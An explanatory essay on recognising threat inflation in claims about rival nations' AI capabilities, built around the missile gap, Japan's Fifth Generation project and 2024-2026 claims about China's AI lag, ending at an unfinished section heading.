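# Detecting threat inflation in claims about rival nations' AI capabilities

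## What threat inflation is and how it can be recognised

Threat inflation means presenting a danger as larger or more urgent than a disinterested reading of the evidence would support. Political scientists have mostly studied it in claims about armies, missiles and terrorists. Governments, companies and campaigners now make similar claims about artificial intelligence, most often in the United States about China, and major policies depend on how strong people in Washington believe Chinese AI to be.

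Export controls are the clearest example of a policy that depends on an estimate of a rival's AI capabilities. In November 2026 the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security announced limits on Chinese firms renting time on the best American chips in data centres abroad, which had weakened earlier rules that stopped them from buying those chips (*BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology*, 2026). Sellers now also need a licence to ship such chips to many buyers in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Chhabra (2025), testifying to the Senate for Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, called chips and chipmaking tools the most significant controllable factor that could let China close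 the gap with the United States. This supports export controls only if the United States is ahead and chips are what keep it ahead.

The same estimates also guide spending. *The Promise and Peril of Threat Politics* (Rosenberg, 2025) describes how supporters of the CHIPS and Science Act, the 2022 law that subsidises American chipmaking, won votes in both parties by stressing the danger of falling behind China. In a joint report on Chinese models, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) put building an American alternative first among its recommendations.

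The size of the American lead also affects how much safety regulation the country thinks it can adopt without falling behind. When the heads of several AI companies called for slower development in September 2026, President Trump refused, saying "Whoever wins AI, wins" (Garekar, 2026, *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*). Even people who want a slowdown disagree about how much of one the lead allows. Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, thinks companies can coordinate a slowdown without giving up the lead. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that this looks feasible because the United States has about nine times China's computing power, even though its lead in research is only a few months. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, believes that making the technology safe would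 take many years of slowdown, far longer than any American lead, and concludes that the United States probably needs an agreement with China.

### The definition and its critics

Thrall and Cramer (2009) give the usual definition of threat inflation in *American Foreign Policy and The Politics of Fear*, a collection of essays on US policy after the attacks of September 2001. They describe it as an attempt by elites to create concern beyond the "scope and urgency that a disinterested analysis would justify". They acknowledge that many scholars, including some of their contributors, find this definition imperfect.

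The word "disinterested" is hard to apply because almost everyone who knows enough about Chinese AI to judge it has a stake in the argument. American laboratories benefit when the government restricts their foreign competitors, chip sellers benefit from looser restrictions, and think-tank analysts need funders and an audience. Critics of threat inflation also have policies to advance. The Quincy Institute's *Threat Inflation and the Chinese Military*, for example, ends by arguing against a major American military buildup.

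This objection is a good reason not to trust any particular person as disinterested. It is a weaker reason to give up disinterest as a standard, because one can apply the standard without finding anyone who meets it. Suppose an analyst accepts a Chinese company's own test scores as proof of Chinese strength but would dismiss an American company's own scores as marketing. The analyst is judging the same kind of evidence by two different rules, and a reader can see that without knowing who pays the analyst's salary.

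Scholars also disagree about whether threat inflation has to be deliberate. Rosenberg reserves the term for people who knowingly exaggerate, and uses "threat emphasis" for those who sincerely believe a danger is massive and appeal to fear to prompt action. Benjamin Friedman, in a chapter for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, applies "threat inflation" to any speech that gives an exaggerated sense of danger, whether or not the speaker is lying. Friedman's broader usage is more practical for checking claims because anyone can compare a statement with the evidence for it, while the speaker's private beliefs may never be known.

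### Why people inflate threats

Thrall and Cramer sort the explanations into four families:

- **Realism:** leaders cannot be sure what another state intends, so they prepare for the worst case, and their caution looks like exaggeration afterwards.
- **Domestic politics:** politicians, agencies and firms promote threats because votes, budgets or contracts depend on them.
- **Psychology:** mental shortcuts distort how people read evidence. They tend, for instance, to put a rival's arms purchases down to a hostile character and their own to circumstances.
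- **Constructivism:** a nation's identity, history and values shape which foreign dangers its people find obvious, and some arguments become so dominant that few people dispute them.

Most scholars accept that several of these causes work together, but the remedy depends on which one matters most. If uncertainty is the main cause, better intelligence should reduce the errors somewhat, though many realists doubt that anything will eliminate them. If the main cause is that people benefit from alarm, better intelligence may change little, because the same people will choose which parts of it to publish.

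Friedman attributes threat inflation to domestic politics and explains why the United States is especially prone to it. The branches of government, congressional committees and agencies share power, and any of them can block a new policy, so advocates have reason to insist that the country is in danger. The benefits of a large defence effort go to a few organisations that care intensely about it, while everyone else bears the costs as slightly higher taxes or debt, so almost nobody has reason to organise against it. Secrecy leaves most of the information about a threat with the agencies that deal with it. The country is also so secure that its mistakes abroad rarely endanger people at home, and Friedman compares its foreign policy to the way rich people shop, without much concern about price.

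Friedman may be too confident about motive. Friedman takes deliberate deception by leaders to be the main source of national errors about threats, but concedes that dishonesty is hard to study because people hide it. The argument about costs and benefits doesn't depend on that claim, and it also applies to AI. Friedman expects a more balanced debate when a policy's costs are concentrated as well as its benefits. Chip controls fit that description, since they take sales away from a handful of very large companies. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (2026) describes a camp opposed to tighter controls around Jensen Huang, who ran the chip designer Nvidia until November 2026. Huang and others argued that such controls would only speed China towards self-reliance. Claims about Chinese AI therefore meet better-funded opposition than most claims about foreign weapons did, though this doesn't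 guarantee that either side is right.

### Error, bias, selection and deception

A false estimate can come about in several ways, and they call for different responses.

An honest error, unlike threat inflation, happens when careful people read the evidence properly and it misleads them. The standard example is the fear of a Nazi atomic bomb. Many of the scientists who pressed for the American bomb project did so because they believed Germany was building one, but Hitler had decided against an all-out effort in June 1942. The scientists were still right to urge the project that year, given how little anyone outside Germany knew, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Why policy makers should beware claims of new 'arms races'*.

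Bias is a consistent slant in how someone interprets evidence, and the person usually doesn't notice it. Thrall and Cramer distinguish unmotivated biases, which are errors of reasoning, from motivated ones, which protect a person's self-regard or justify a decision already made. People with a motivated bias can look self-serving while sincerely believing that they are acting for the nation.

Selective presentation can mislead without any false statement. Friedman imagines someone warning a skier on the beginners' slopes of New Hampshire about avalanches by telling stories of skiers buried in the Canadian Rockies. Every story is true, but the skier comes away with a false idea of the risk because the speaker left out the probability of an avalanche. In AI, the equivalent would be an official announcing that a Chinese model beat the best American one on a test, without mentioning nine other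 tests on which it lost.

Deception, in which the speaker knows the claim goes beyond the evidence, is the hardest of these to establish. Donald Rumsfeld, the US defence secretary during the Iraq war, told staff in a memo to "keep elevating the threat", which Rosenberg cites as a case of threat politics. Even this memo does not prove deception, since Rumsfeld may have thought the threat deserved the attention.

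Friedman uses "threat inflation" broadly, to cover claims exaggerated through bias, selection or deception, but not through honest error. An estimate that turned out too high may therefore not have been inflated. Three sorts of evidence would help to show that it was.

One sign of threat inflation is dissent that nobody answered. If specialists gave reasoned objections at the time and their superiors left them out of the estimate, then those superiors passed over a more careful reading that was available. This happened to the US Army and Navy over the "missile gap", the mistaken belief of the late 1950s that the Soviet Union led in long-range missiles. But nearly every estimate has some dissenter, and dissenters also have budgets to defend, so the test is whether the people in charge replied to the argument.

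Another sign is a record of errors in the same direction. If an estimator's mistakes were independent and as likely to be high as low, ten mistakes would all be high about once in a thousand times. Critics found a similar pattern in the work of Team B, a panel of outside experts who reassessed Soviet forces for the CIA in 1976. But mistakes are often not independent, since one wrong assumption about a rival's factories can raise ten estimates together. An estimator asked for the worst case should also overestimate most of the time, and the fault then lies with whoever later presents the worst case as the likely one.

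The third is a public statement that is stronger than the secret text it is based on. The Quincy Institute points out that leaders can inflate a threat even when their own agencies have assessed it fairly accurately. Comparing the two texts can expose the exaggeration, as it did with the 2002 estimate of Iraq's weapons, though the public may have to wait years for the secret version.

Underestimating a threat is also a failure, and the same tests apply. Officials can ignore a dissenter who warned of danger just as easily as one who doubted it. Politicians generally fear underestimating a threat more than overestimating it. Rosenberg finds that appearing to underestimate one can do them far more political damage. In one exception, Barack Obama mocked Mitt Romney during the 2012 presidential campaign for calling Russia America's biggest geopolitical threat, and Romney suffered politically for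 it.

It is fairer to judge a warning by the evidence available when it was made than by what happened later. Hindsight can make a loose warning seem wise or a reasonable fear seem foolish. Romney's remark looked much better after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, while the fear of a German atomic bomb can look foolish because Germany never built one. Outcomes are also hard to interpret when a warning leads to action. If the United States restricts chip exports because officials fear that China will catch up, and China then fails to catch up, the fear may have been exaggerated or the restrictions may have worked.

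### What is different about AI

An AI model is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large collection of numbers, called parameters or weights, which developers adjust by training it on data. A frontier model is one of the most capable general models at a given date, so a model can lose the label without changing. Some developers keep their weights private and sell access over the internet, while others publish them as open-weight models that anyone can download and run. The House Homeland Security Committee found that Chinese open-weight models are already in wide use across the American economy. People compare models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a rule for scoring the answers.

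Compute is the amount of calculation used to train or run a model. Anthropic, which favours tight chip controls, calls it the most important ingredient of a frontier model. The amount depends on how many chips a developer has, how fast they are, how long they run and how much of that time they do useful work. Ten thousand chips, each capable of a million billion operations a second, would perform about 3.5 × 10²⁵ operations if they ran for 100 days at 40 per cent of full speed. An outsider whose estimate of the number of chips is off by half will get the total wrong by half too.

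AI capability is harder to measure than a missile arsenal because it has no natural unit to count. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) asks which capabilities a country would have to lead on, by how much and for how long, to be ahead in AI. The choice of measure affects how large a lead appears. Parrack's figures, for example, describe the same American lead as a ninefold advantage in compute and a few months' advantage in research. Software is also harder to verify from outside than conventional weapons. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists cites a warning by the AI expert Missy Cummings that a country could fake advances fairly easily, and that others might then spend heavily trying to match capabilities nobody has.

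Claims about an AI model are easier to check once it has been released than claims about missiles usually were. An American analyst who doubts a claim about a Chinese open-weight model can download the model the same day and test it on problems its developers have never seen. Such tests are incomplete, and the House Homeland Security Committee cautions that ordinary evaluations may miss differences in how Chinese models behave and how secure they are. The tests also cover only what a company has chosen to release. Outsiders have to rely on inference for models still in training and the chips used to train them.

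## Restating a claim so that it can be checked

"The Soviets are ahead in missiles" and "China is close behind in AI" sound like statements of fact, but neither is specific enough for anyone to prove it wrong. Before looking for evidence, it helps to rewrite the claim by asking five questions:

1. What quantity is the speaker claiming?
2. At what date?
3. Does it exist already, or is it a projection?
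4. What is the speaker comparing it with?
5. What observation would show that the claim is wrong?

Speakers often leave some of these questions unanswered. The answer may turn up in an earlier interview or in the report behind the claim. If it doesn't, a checker should record it as missing, because substituting a reasonable guess produces a claim the speaker never made.

The missile gap is a good case to practise on because the US government has declassified the estimates behind it, and analysts later worked out how many missiles the Soviet Union had deployed.

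### From the bomber gap to the missile gap

In the mid-1950s, Washington thought the Soviet Union was building a large fleet of long-range bombers. Bird and Bird write in *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, a CIA booklet, that this fear was fading just as fear of Soviet missiles took hold. By February 1960, in the State Department's *Soviet Capabilities for Strategic Attack Through Mid-1964*, the US intelligence agencies estimated that the Soviet Union would have 135 heavy bombers in the middle of that year and no more than 150 at any point up to 1964. Howard Stoertz, a CIA official, recalled in a 1968 paper kept with the CIA's *History of the "Missile Gap"* (1970) that analysts had seen Moscow cut back its bombers and presumed it was doing so in favour of missiles, so correcting the bomber overestimate helped to produce the missile overestimate.

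The fear about missiles began in 1957, when the Soviet Union announced in August that it had tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), a rocket able to carry a nuclear warhead between continents, and in October launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. An analyst at the National Security Agency recalled in *Reflections on the Soviet Strategic Missile Threat of 1960* that by that year's presidential campaign, newspapers were crediting the Soviet Union with hundreds of operational launchers and John Kennedy was blaming the Eisenhower administration for letting a missile gap open. The Soviet Union had four launchers in the summer of 1960, according to Parkinson and Potter's *Closing the Missile Gap*, a once-secret CIA history.

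Most of the figures in the dispute came from National Intelligence Estimates (NIEs), which are formal joint judgments by the US intelligence agencies in which any agency could record a dissent. The agencies finished the CIA's *The Soviet ICBM Program* (1957) two months after Sputnik. The State Department has published several later estimates, including *Soviet Capabilities in Guided Missiles and Space Vehicles* (1958), *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack Through Mid-1965* (August 1960) and *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961). The table's mid-1961 figures for the August 1960 estimate come from a later summary, the CIA's *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961).

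| Estimate | Main figures | Differing views |
|---|---|---|
| December 1957 (11-10-57) | Up to 10 prototype missiles between mid-1958 and mid-1959; capacity for 100 about a year later, and for 500 after two or three years | – |
| 1958 (11-5-58) | 10 prototypes during 1959; capacity for 100 in 1960, and for 500 in 1961 or 1962 | – |
| February 1960 (11-8-59) | 35 missiles on launchers in mid-1960; 140–200 in mid-1961; 350–450 in mid-1963 | Army and Navy: about 140 in mid-1961. Air Force: 185 in mid-1961, 640 in mid-1963 |
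| August 1960 (11-8-60) | CIA's view: 150 in mid-1961; 400 in mid-1963 | Army and Navy: 50, then 200. Air Force: 200, then 700 |
| June 1961 (11-8-61) | 50–100 in mid-1961; 150–300 in mid-1963 | Army and Navy: "a few", then 100–200. Air Force: at least 120, then 550 |
| September 1961 (11-8/1-61) | 10–25 launchers at that time; 75–125 in mid-1963 | Air Force: about 50 in mid-1961, 250 in mid-1963 |
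| **Launchers actually deployed** | **4 in mid-1960; 4 in mid-1961; 38 in mid-1962; 91 in mid-1963** | |

In September 1961, US intelligence agencies estimated that the Soviet Union had 10 to 25 missile launchers. They chose the low end in case the Soviet Union could fire only a token salvo, and the high end in case some bases had escaped detection. Analysts who studied the whole Soviet programme later in the 1960s put the number at four, but some accounts of the missile gap attribute that figure to the 1961 estimate. This mistake makes the agencies look more accurate than they were.

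### What the estimates counted

The first two estimates in the table were about industrial capacity. In 1957 the agencies called 10 missiles a "first operational capability" and 500 a "substantial" one, and noted that both definitions were arbitrary. They then worked out how soon the Soviet Union could reach those numbers. In the 1958 estimate they warned in a footnote that the figures of 100 and 500 "do not represent an estimate of probable Soviet requirements or stockpiles". They also admitted they had no direct evidence of Soviet preparations to produce or deploy the missiles.

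The figure of 500 was therefore an estimate of how fast Soviet industry could build missiles if it tried, but many people took it as a forecast of how many there would be. In 1959 Defence Secretary Neil McElroy testified that the Soviet Union "could have" three times as many missiles as the United States in the near future. In January 1960 his successor, Thomas Gates, told Congress that there was no gap, because the agencies were now estimating what the Soviet Union intended to build. Senator Lyndon Johnson demanded to know why the basis for the estimate had changed. Allen Dulles, the director of the CIA, replied that new evidence had also played a part, but the senators remained sceptical.

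The unit also changed in February 1960, when the agencies began concentrating on missiles on launchers, because a missile without a launcher is of little military use. They expected the total stock in mid-1961 to be 175 to 270 missiles, with 140 to 200 of them on launchers. A politician could have accurately quoted either 140 or 270 from the same table.

Dates mattered because the Soviet missile force did eventually grow. It had 91 launchers by mid-1963, more than twenty times as many as two years earlier. Anyone who had said in 1959 that the Soviet Union was "going to have" a large missile force could have claimed to be right in the end, unless they had specified "by mid-1961". The agencies also changed their expected date for the first 10 missiles. They had once put it in 1960 or 1961, then brought it forward after Sputnik, according to the CIA's *Soviet ICBM and Other Ballistic Missiles*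 (1957), and later pushed it back.

### Whether the missiles existed, and Khrushchev's bluff

Even the figures for missiles already in place were partly assumptions. In August 1960 the agencies still estimated that the Soviet Union had had about 10 missiles ready for use on 1 January, though they could not positively identify any operational launch site apart from the test range. A related estimate, the State Department's *National Intelligence Estimate*, explains that they inferred regular production had begun largely from the tests, because enough time had passed since the first firings, most firings had succeeded, and their pace had picked up in 1959. The Army's intelligence chief objected that there was no evidence that the Soviet Union had built more missiles than it needed for testing.

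In February 1959 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, declared that "we have organized the mass production of intercontinental ballistic missiles". CIA analysts accepted this as fact in a paper that June, according to Parkinson and Potter. In 1961 Oleg Penkovskiy, a Soviet colonel who spied for the CIA and the British, told them that the missile gap was a hoax. He said Khrushchev wanted people to believe in a tremendous programme when it was practically non-existent. He also warned that the Soviet Union would eventually have many missiles.

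The analysts believed Soviet announcements because, as they had noted in 1957, past statements of this kind usually reflected something the Soviet Union had done or was sure it could do. But those statements concerned tests, which American monitoring stations could detect. Sherman Kent, who oversaw the drafting of the estimates, wrote in 1961 that the agencies were confident they had detected virtually every successful launch, but that their evidence about production was "fragmentary and equivocal". Khrushchev could therefore exaggerate production with little risk of exposure. A rival's good record on statements that outsiders can check is weak evidence that its other statements are true.

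Bluffing had already worked once, during the Suez crisis of 1956, when the Soviet premier, Nikolai Bulganin, hinted that missiles might strike Britain. The NSA analyst points out that the Soviet missile then in service could not reach England, and that engineers had not yet test-fired the one that could. A Royal Air Force intelligence officer later told the analyst that Britain had nevertheless called home two of its four squadrons in the area because of the threat.

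### What Americans compared them with

The missile gap was the difference between two numbers of different kinds. *What was the Missile Gap?*, by the CIA, explains that the comparison set the missiles that the agencies thought the Soviets might have in future against those that the American government had already scheduled. The Soviet figure allowed for a great effort that nobody had yet observed, while the American figure assumed that Washington would stick to its existing plans. In fact, Washington started or sped up about a dozen strategic weapons programmes after the Soviet successes of 1957, according to Bird and Bird.

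If a rival could build faster than one's own government currently plans to, comparing the rival's capacity with those plans will tend to show a gap. It would have been fairer to compare the missiles the Soviet Union and the United States had deployed, or what each country's industry could build. Once the agencies had good evidence, they found that the United States was ahead in missile programmes.

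Counting only ICBMs also left out most of the forces each side could use. In February 1960 the agencies considered a crash programme that would give the Soviet Union 400 to 500 missiles on launchers by mid-1961. They concluded that even with that many, the Soviet Union would have to expect retaliation from American bombers in the air, surviving missile sites, aircraft carriers and submarines. They did not think Soviet planners would regard such a force as "decisive military superiority". The Air Force disagreed, and thought Moscow was seeking decisive superiority.

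### What would have proved the claim wrong

One part of the story was properly tested. In November 1958 a panel of missile experts that advised the CIA expected the Soviet Union to carry out 20 to 30 more ICBM tests by the following July. When the panel met again in August 1959, it learned that there had been only 15. It concluded that the Soviet programme was "deliberate", which contradicted the earlier belief in a crash effort. The panel could reach that conclusion because it had forecast a number of tests and the United States could count them.

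Counting deployed missiles was much harder. The Air Force kept a long list of suspected launch sites, and in early 1960 the agencies set up a working group to examine the evidence for them. The group looked at about 95 places, confirmed only the test range at Tyuratam, and rated four others as possible and none as probable. CIA analysts had also estimated from American experience that a programme of 500 missiles would need hundreds of thousands of construction workers, perhaps half a million, and nobody had seen anything on that scale. The CIA (1961) acknowledged in an annex to a later estimate that American experience was an imperfect guide, because the two countries might deploy their missiles differently.

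None of this settled the argument, because American spy planes had not covered large parts of the Soviet Union. The estimators reasoned, correctly, that a lack of firm evidence of deployment did not mean there was no deployment, but this left little that could count against their forecast. In August 1960 the Army's intelligence chief complained that much of the direct evidence was negative and that rejecting it as insufficient led to "unrealistic over-estimation". The Air Force instead thought the agencies were failing to find the missiles, and raised its own forecast.

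The services also had money at stake. A large Soviet missile force strengthened the Air Force's case for more bombers and missiles, and its generals publicly challenged Eisenhower's defence policy, with support from senators including Kennedy and Johnson. Parkinson and Potter count 36 dissenting footnotes in the August 1960 estimate, which they conclude served the short-term interests of the individual services. The Army and Navy had a financial motive for low figures, since they competed with the Air Force for funds, but that does not show their figures were wrong. Their forecast of 50 missiles for mid-1961 was far too high, but it was the closest anyone made that year.

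Satellite photographs settled the matter. American U-2 spy flights over the Soviet Union ended in May 1960, after the Soviets shot one down, but that August a satellite of the secret CORONA programme returned the first usable pictures. By the summer of 1961 the pictures were good enough to identify missile bases. Penkovskiy's reports helped explain the pictures, as did signs of a disaster at the test range in October 1960, when a new type of missile exploded. The first Soviet ICBM was reliable but enormous, and it could not be kept fuelled for long. The agencies concluded that Soviet leaders had probably chosen around 1958 to deploy only a few and wait for a smaller model.

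A rough calculation shows how strong this evidence was. According to a fuller text of the September 1961 estimate, the State Department's *National Intelligence Estimate, NIE 11–8/1–61* (1961), a typical new base had eight launchers, and the agencies had good coverage of more than half of the areas where bases were most likely. With 140 launchers, the Soviet Union would have needed 17 or 18 such bases. If those bases were spread evenly, the agencies should have found about nine. They had confirmed three, all still under construction, and had identified two other possible ones.

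The Air Force still dissented and put the number at about 50. One of its reasons was that the Soviet Union's "current aggressive foreign policy indicates a substantial ICBM capability", but this reasoning would count a successful bluff as evidence that the missiles existed.

### Who was responsible for the scare

Secrecy hid much of the doubt from voters. The agencies classified their estimates, Gates and Dulles testified in closed hearings, and the public did not learn before the 1960 election that a working group had found no operational base outside the test range. In the NSA analyst's view, Kennedy was only repeating what the intelligence agencies believed at the time. The September 1961 estimate was also top secret, but newspaper readers learned its main finding four days later because Joseph Alsop, a columnist who had promoted the missile gap, leaked it.

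Stoertz's paper gives the CIA's own defence, that the estimates "contributed to the 'missile gap' crisis, but they did not cause it". Stoertz blames the shock of Soviet successes in rocketry and the public comparisons with planned American forces. The agencies did not make those comparisons or publish their estimates, though politicians on both sides used them. The agencies would have preferred to give no numbers, but defence planners needed some. Kent likewise wrote in 1961 that the evidence on production was so poor that "we would prefer to pass over it completely".

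This is a reasonable defence of the 1957 and 1958 estimates, in which the agencies labelled the large numbers arbitrary. It works less well for February 1960. By then they were forecasting what the Soviet Union would probably have, and their figure for mid-1961 was 35 to 50 times too high. Stoertz acknowledges that the estimates "grossly overestimated" Soviet prospects.

### David Sacks and the six-to-nine-month lead

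On 8 June 2026 David Sacks, a technology investor and former White House "AI czar", told a television interviewer, "We're only six to nine months ahead of China." He was arguing against an "FDA for AI", a regulator that would approve AI models as the Food and Drug Administration approves medicines, according to Fox Business' *Ex-White House 'AI czar' warns US could lose AI race to China* (2026). Later that month Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* repeated the figure without explaining what it measured, and also cited a Stanford report suggesting that Chinese models had largely erased the American advantage in quality. The two claims may be about different things, which would explain why they seem to conflict.

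Sacks gave the American lead in months without saying what it was a lead in. Earlier, after the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, he had noted that R1 was about as capable as a model OpenAI had released some four months before, and put the American lead at three to six months (Fox News' *China is 'hot on our heels' in AI race*). He gave the same range that June, as Alper (2025) reported in *China is only 3-6 months behind US in AI, Trump official says*. The White House then clarified that he meant AI models, and that Chinese chips were one to two years behind, according to TrendForce's *China Just 3-6 Months Behind US in AI Models*. The 2026 figure was therefore probably also a lag between models, meaning the time between one country reaching a level of capability and the other reaching it. Such a lag can be computed in several ways, and Sacks did not specify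 one.

Sacks put the American lead at three to six months in 2025 and six to nine months in 2026. If he used the same measure both times, the lead held steady or grew. His conclusion stayed the same, as he warned in 2025 that too much regulation could damage American innovation and in 2026 that it could make the United States lose the race. Both leads are short enough to worry someone who thinks regulation causes long delays, but his argument evidently does not depend much on the exact number.

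The claim of a lead was about June 2026, while the warning about losing the race was a projection with no date. Sacks had been more specific in May, when he predicted that Chinese and other models would have advanced cyber capabilities "within the next six months or so" (Fox Business' *Ex-White House 'AI czar' says US, China could find AI common ground*). That period ended in about November, but Sacks never defined "advanced", so his supporters and critics can disagree about whether the prediction came true.

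It is also unclear which models Sacks was comparing. In June 2026 Anthropic had two powerful new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and the Trump administration was still debating how to release them. Counting them could make the American lead look longer than counting only generally available models. Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, told Axios it was "quite possible" that Chinese developers also had very good unreleased models. Comparing the best unreleased American model with the best public Chinese one would repeat the mistake of the missile gap, but in America's favor.

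A checkable version of the claim might be that on 8 June 2026, the best publicly available Chinese model did about as well on a named set of tests as the best American model available between early September and early December 2025. The lead was shorter than Sacks said if the Chinese model matched an American one that first appeared in March 2026, and longer if it could not match the American models of August 2025.

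Five weeks after the interview, the Chinese company Moonshot AI released its Kimi K3 model. Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026) reports that it beat Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in blind tests of front-end coding (building the parts of a website that users see). If Sacks had named front-end coding in June, this result would have cast serious doubt on a lead of six months or more. Because he named no task, the result did not refute his claim, and he cited Kimi K3 as a further reason not to regulate.

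That October Jake Sullivan, formerly President Biden's national security adviser, also put the American lead at about six months, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Jake Sullivan, Ylli Bajraktari Warn of Narrowing Gap in AI Development* (2026). He cautioned against sacrificing safety to stay ahead. Sullivan and Sacks roughly agreed about the size of the lead, so measuring it better would not have settled their disagreement about policy.

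## Telling a rival's plans from its abilities

Khrushchev had almost no long-range missiles in 1961, but he wanted a large force and soon began to build one. Americans who took this ambition as proof that he already had the missiles were wrong, but it would also have been a mistake to conclude from how few he had that he did not want more.

Once a checker has restated a claim, the next step is to sort the evidence for it into four types:

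1. A stated aim is what leaders, officials or companies say they want.
2. A budget is money that someone has committed to the aim.
3. A programme under way has people and equipment already at work.
4. A demonstrated result is something that outsiders have seen working, preferably under conditions they chose.

A rival's plans and spending don't prove its abilities. The Chinese government, for example, steers money towards favoured industries through "guidance funds", which mix state and private capital. Researchers at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology found that most of these funds fall short of their ambitions because of unrealistic goals, bureaucracy and poor management, according to the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024). Apparent results can also mislead. When the Chinese company Baidu presented its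 Ernie chatbot in early 2023, its chief executive admitted halfway through a demonstration billed as live that it was a recording.

Chinese plans often succeed, though. The commission cites a newspaper's estimate that China had met or exceeded 86 per cent of the targets in Made in China 2025, an industrial plan from 2015. A country can also get results without announcing its plans. The Manhattan Project, the American effort to build the atomic bomb, had no public aim or budget until it had succeeded. A stated aim is therefore worth taking seriously, but it is a poor guide to what a rival can do, as Team B showed when it judged Soviet weapons by Soviet aims.

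### Japan's Fifth Generation project

In 1981 Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry announced a plan to leap ahead in computing with a "fifth generation" of machines that would reason from stored knowledge, translate between languages and talk with users in ordinary speech. The following year it opened a research institute in Tokyo, staffed it with engineers on loan from Japan's big electronics companies, and gave it ten years to build them.

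In *The Fifth Generation* (1983), Edward Feigenbaum, a computer scientist at Stanford, and the writer Pamela McCorduck warned that Japan could dominate the computer industry if the United States did not respond. They expected knowledge to become the main source of national wealth. They acknowledged that Japan's plan was risky, but thought that even partial success would give Japan a great advantage. They wanted the US government to set up a national centre for the technology.

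By then the ministry had announced its aim and funded the work, and researchers had started. But Japan had no machine that could do what the ministry had promised. The case for expecting one rested largely on Japan's success in cars, televisions and memory chips. That record deserved some weight, but in those industries Japanese companies had improved products that already existed, whereas nobody in any country knew how to build a computer that could hold a conversation.

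Western governments responded before there were any results to judge. In 1983 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, began a Strategic Computing Initiative whose goals included driverless military vehicles and an electronic assistant for fighter pilots. Roland and Shiman's *Strategic Computing* (2002) puts the extra spending on computer research at $1 billion over ten years. American computer and chip companies also funded a joint laboratory in Texas. Britain started the Alvey Programme, which cost about £350 million, £200 million of it from the government. Many researchers had wanted such programmes anyway, but fear of Japan helped them get the money.

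Japan spent a little over $400 million on its Fifth Generation project, as Andrew Pollack reported in the New York Times when the project ended in 1992 (*"Fifth Generation" Became Japan's Lost Generation*). DARPA's programme was broader, but it cost more than twice as much as the Japanese project that had helped to justify it.

The Tokyo institute built prototype computers with hundreds of processors working in parallel, along with the software to run them. The computers were designed for a style of programming in which the user supplies facts and rules and the machine derives conclusions from them. Few companies wanted them, because ordinary commercial computers were improving so fast that they could soon do similar work for less. The institute never produced the promised machines that could converse and translate, and the ministry eventually offered the institute's software free to anyone,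 including foreigners.

Feigenbaum and McCorduck were right about Japan's intentions, and the government funded the project for a full decade. They were also right that AI would become important enough for countries to compete over, though this took about forty years and came mainly from training networks on data instead of writing rules. Japanese companies did overtake American ones in memory chips in the 1980s, but the evidence for that was the chips they sold. A careful reader in 1983 could have accepted everything the book said about Japan's plans and still waited for a working machine before believing that Japan was ahead.

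### The call for an AGI Manhattan Project

The current alarm is about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means an AI system that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission used its first recommendation to ask Congress to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. The government would sign multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and the defence secretary would give AI supplies a high-priority rating.

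Congress set up the commission in 2000 to study relations with China, and Hyperdimensional's *Questions, Unasked and Unanswered* describes it as well respected in Washington. Martina and Tong (2024) reported for Reuters, in *U.S. Government Commission Pushes Manhattan Project-Style AI Initiative*, that the commission gave no specific investment strategies. One commissioner, Jacob Helberg, told Reuters that "China is racing towards AGI".

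The commission's chapter on technology contains a great deal of evidence about Chinese AI, which can be sorted into the four types:

| Type | Evidence the commission gave | Bearing on a race to AGI |
|---|---|---|
| Stated aim | A 2017 plan to lead the world in AI by 2030; the "AI+" initiative to spread digital technology through the economy | Shows a wish to lead in AI, which need not mean AGI |
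| Budget | $47.5 billion for the third phase of a state-backed chip fund; $6.2 billion of government money for a network of data centres | Chips and data centres are useful for any kind of AI |
| Programme under way | A national computing network under construction; about 50 companies developing AI models | Would look much the same with or without a race to AGI |
| Demonstrated result | Two Chinese models that some analysts judged similar in quality to OpenAI's GPT-4 by June 2024 | Shows real ability, but more than a year after GPT-4 came out |

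The commission itself concluded that the United States led in AI models, advanced chips and computing power. It also thought that, with current technology and without outside help, China was unlikely to catch up on high-end AI chips at scale.

The journalist Garrison Lovely criticized the report the day it came out, in Obsolete's *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race*. Lovely found only a handful of mentions of AGI in the report's 793 pages, all in the sections recommending that the United States race to build AGI. The 2017 plan set a goal of world leadership, but its target size for China's AI industry in 2030 was about $190 billion, less than a quarter of one forecast for the world market that year. Lovely took this as a sign of ordinary industrial ambition.

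Lovely also listed technical mistakes. The commission referred to a product, "ChatGPT-3", that never existed, and described the company OpenAI as a model. It defined AGI first as systems "as good as or better than" people, and then as systems that would surpass the sharpest minds at every task. A government could meet the first standard while remaining far from the second.

The mistakes suggest that the commission was careless about the technology, but they have little bearing on what Beijing wants. The missing evidence is much more serious because the commission proposed a national effort modeled on a wartime one, and one of its members justified it with a claim about China that the report did not support. Lovely said the report should have included solid evidence of a race if the commissioners had any, but did not deny that China was racing.

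### Whether the race began as a fiction

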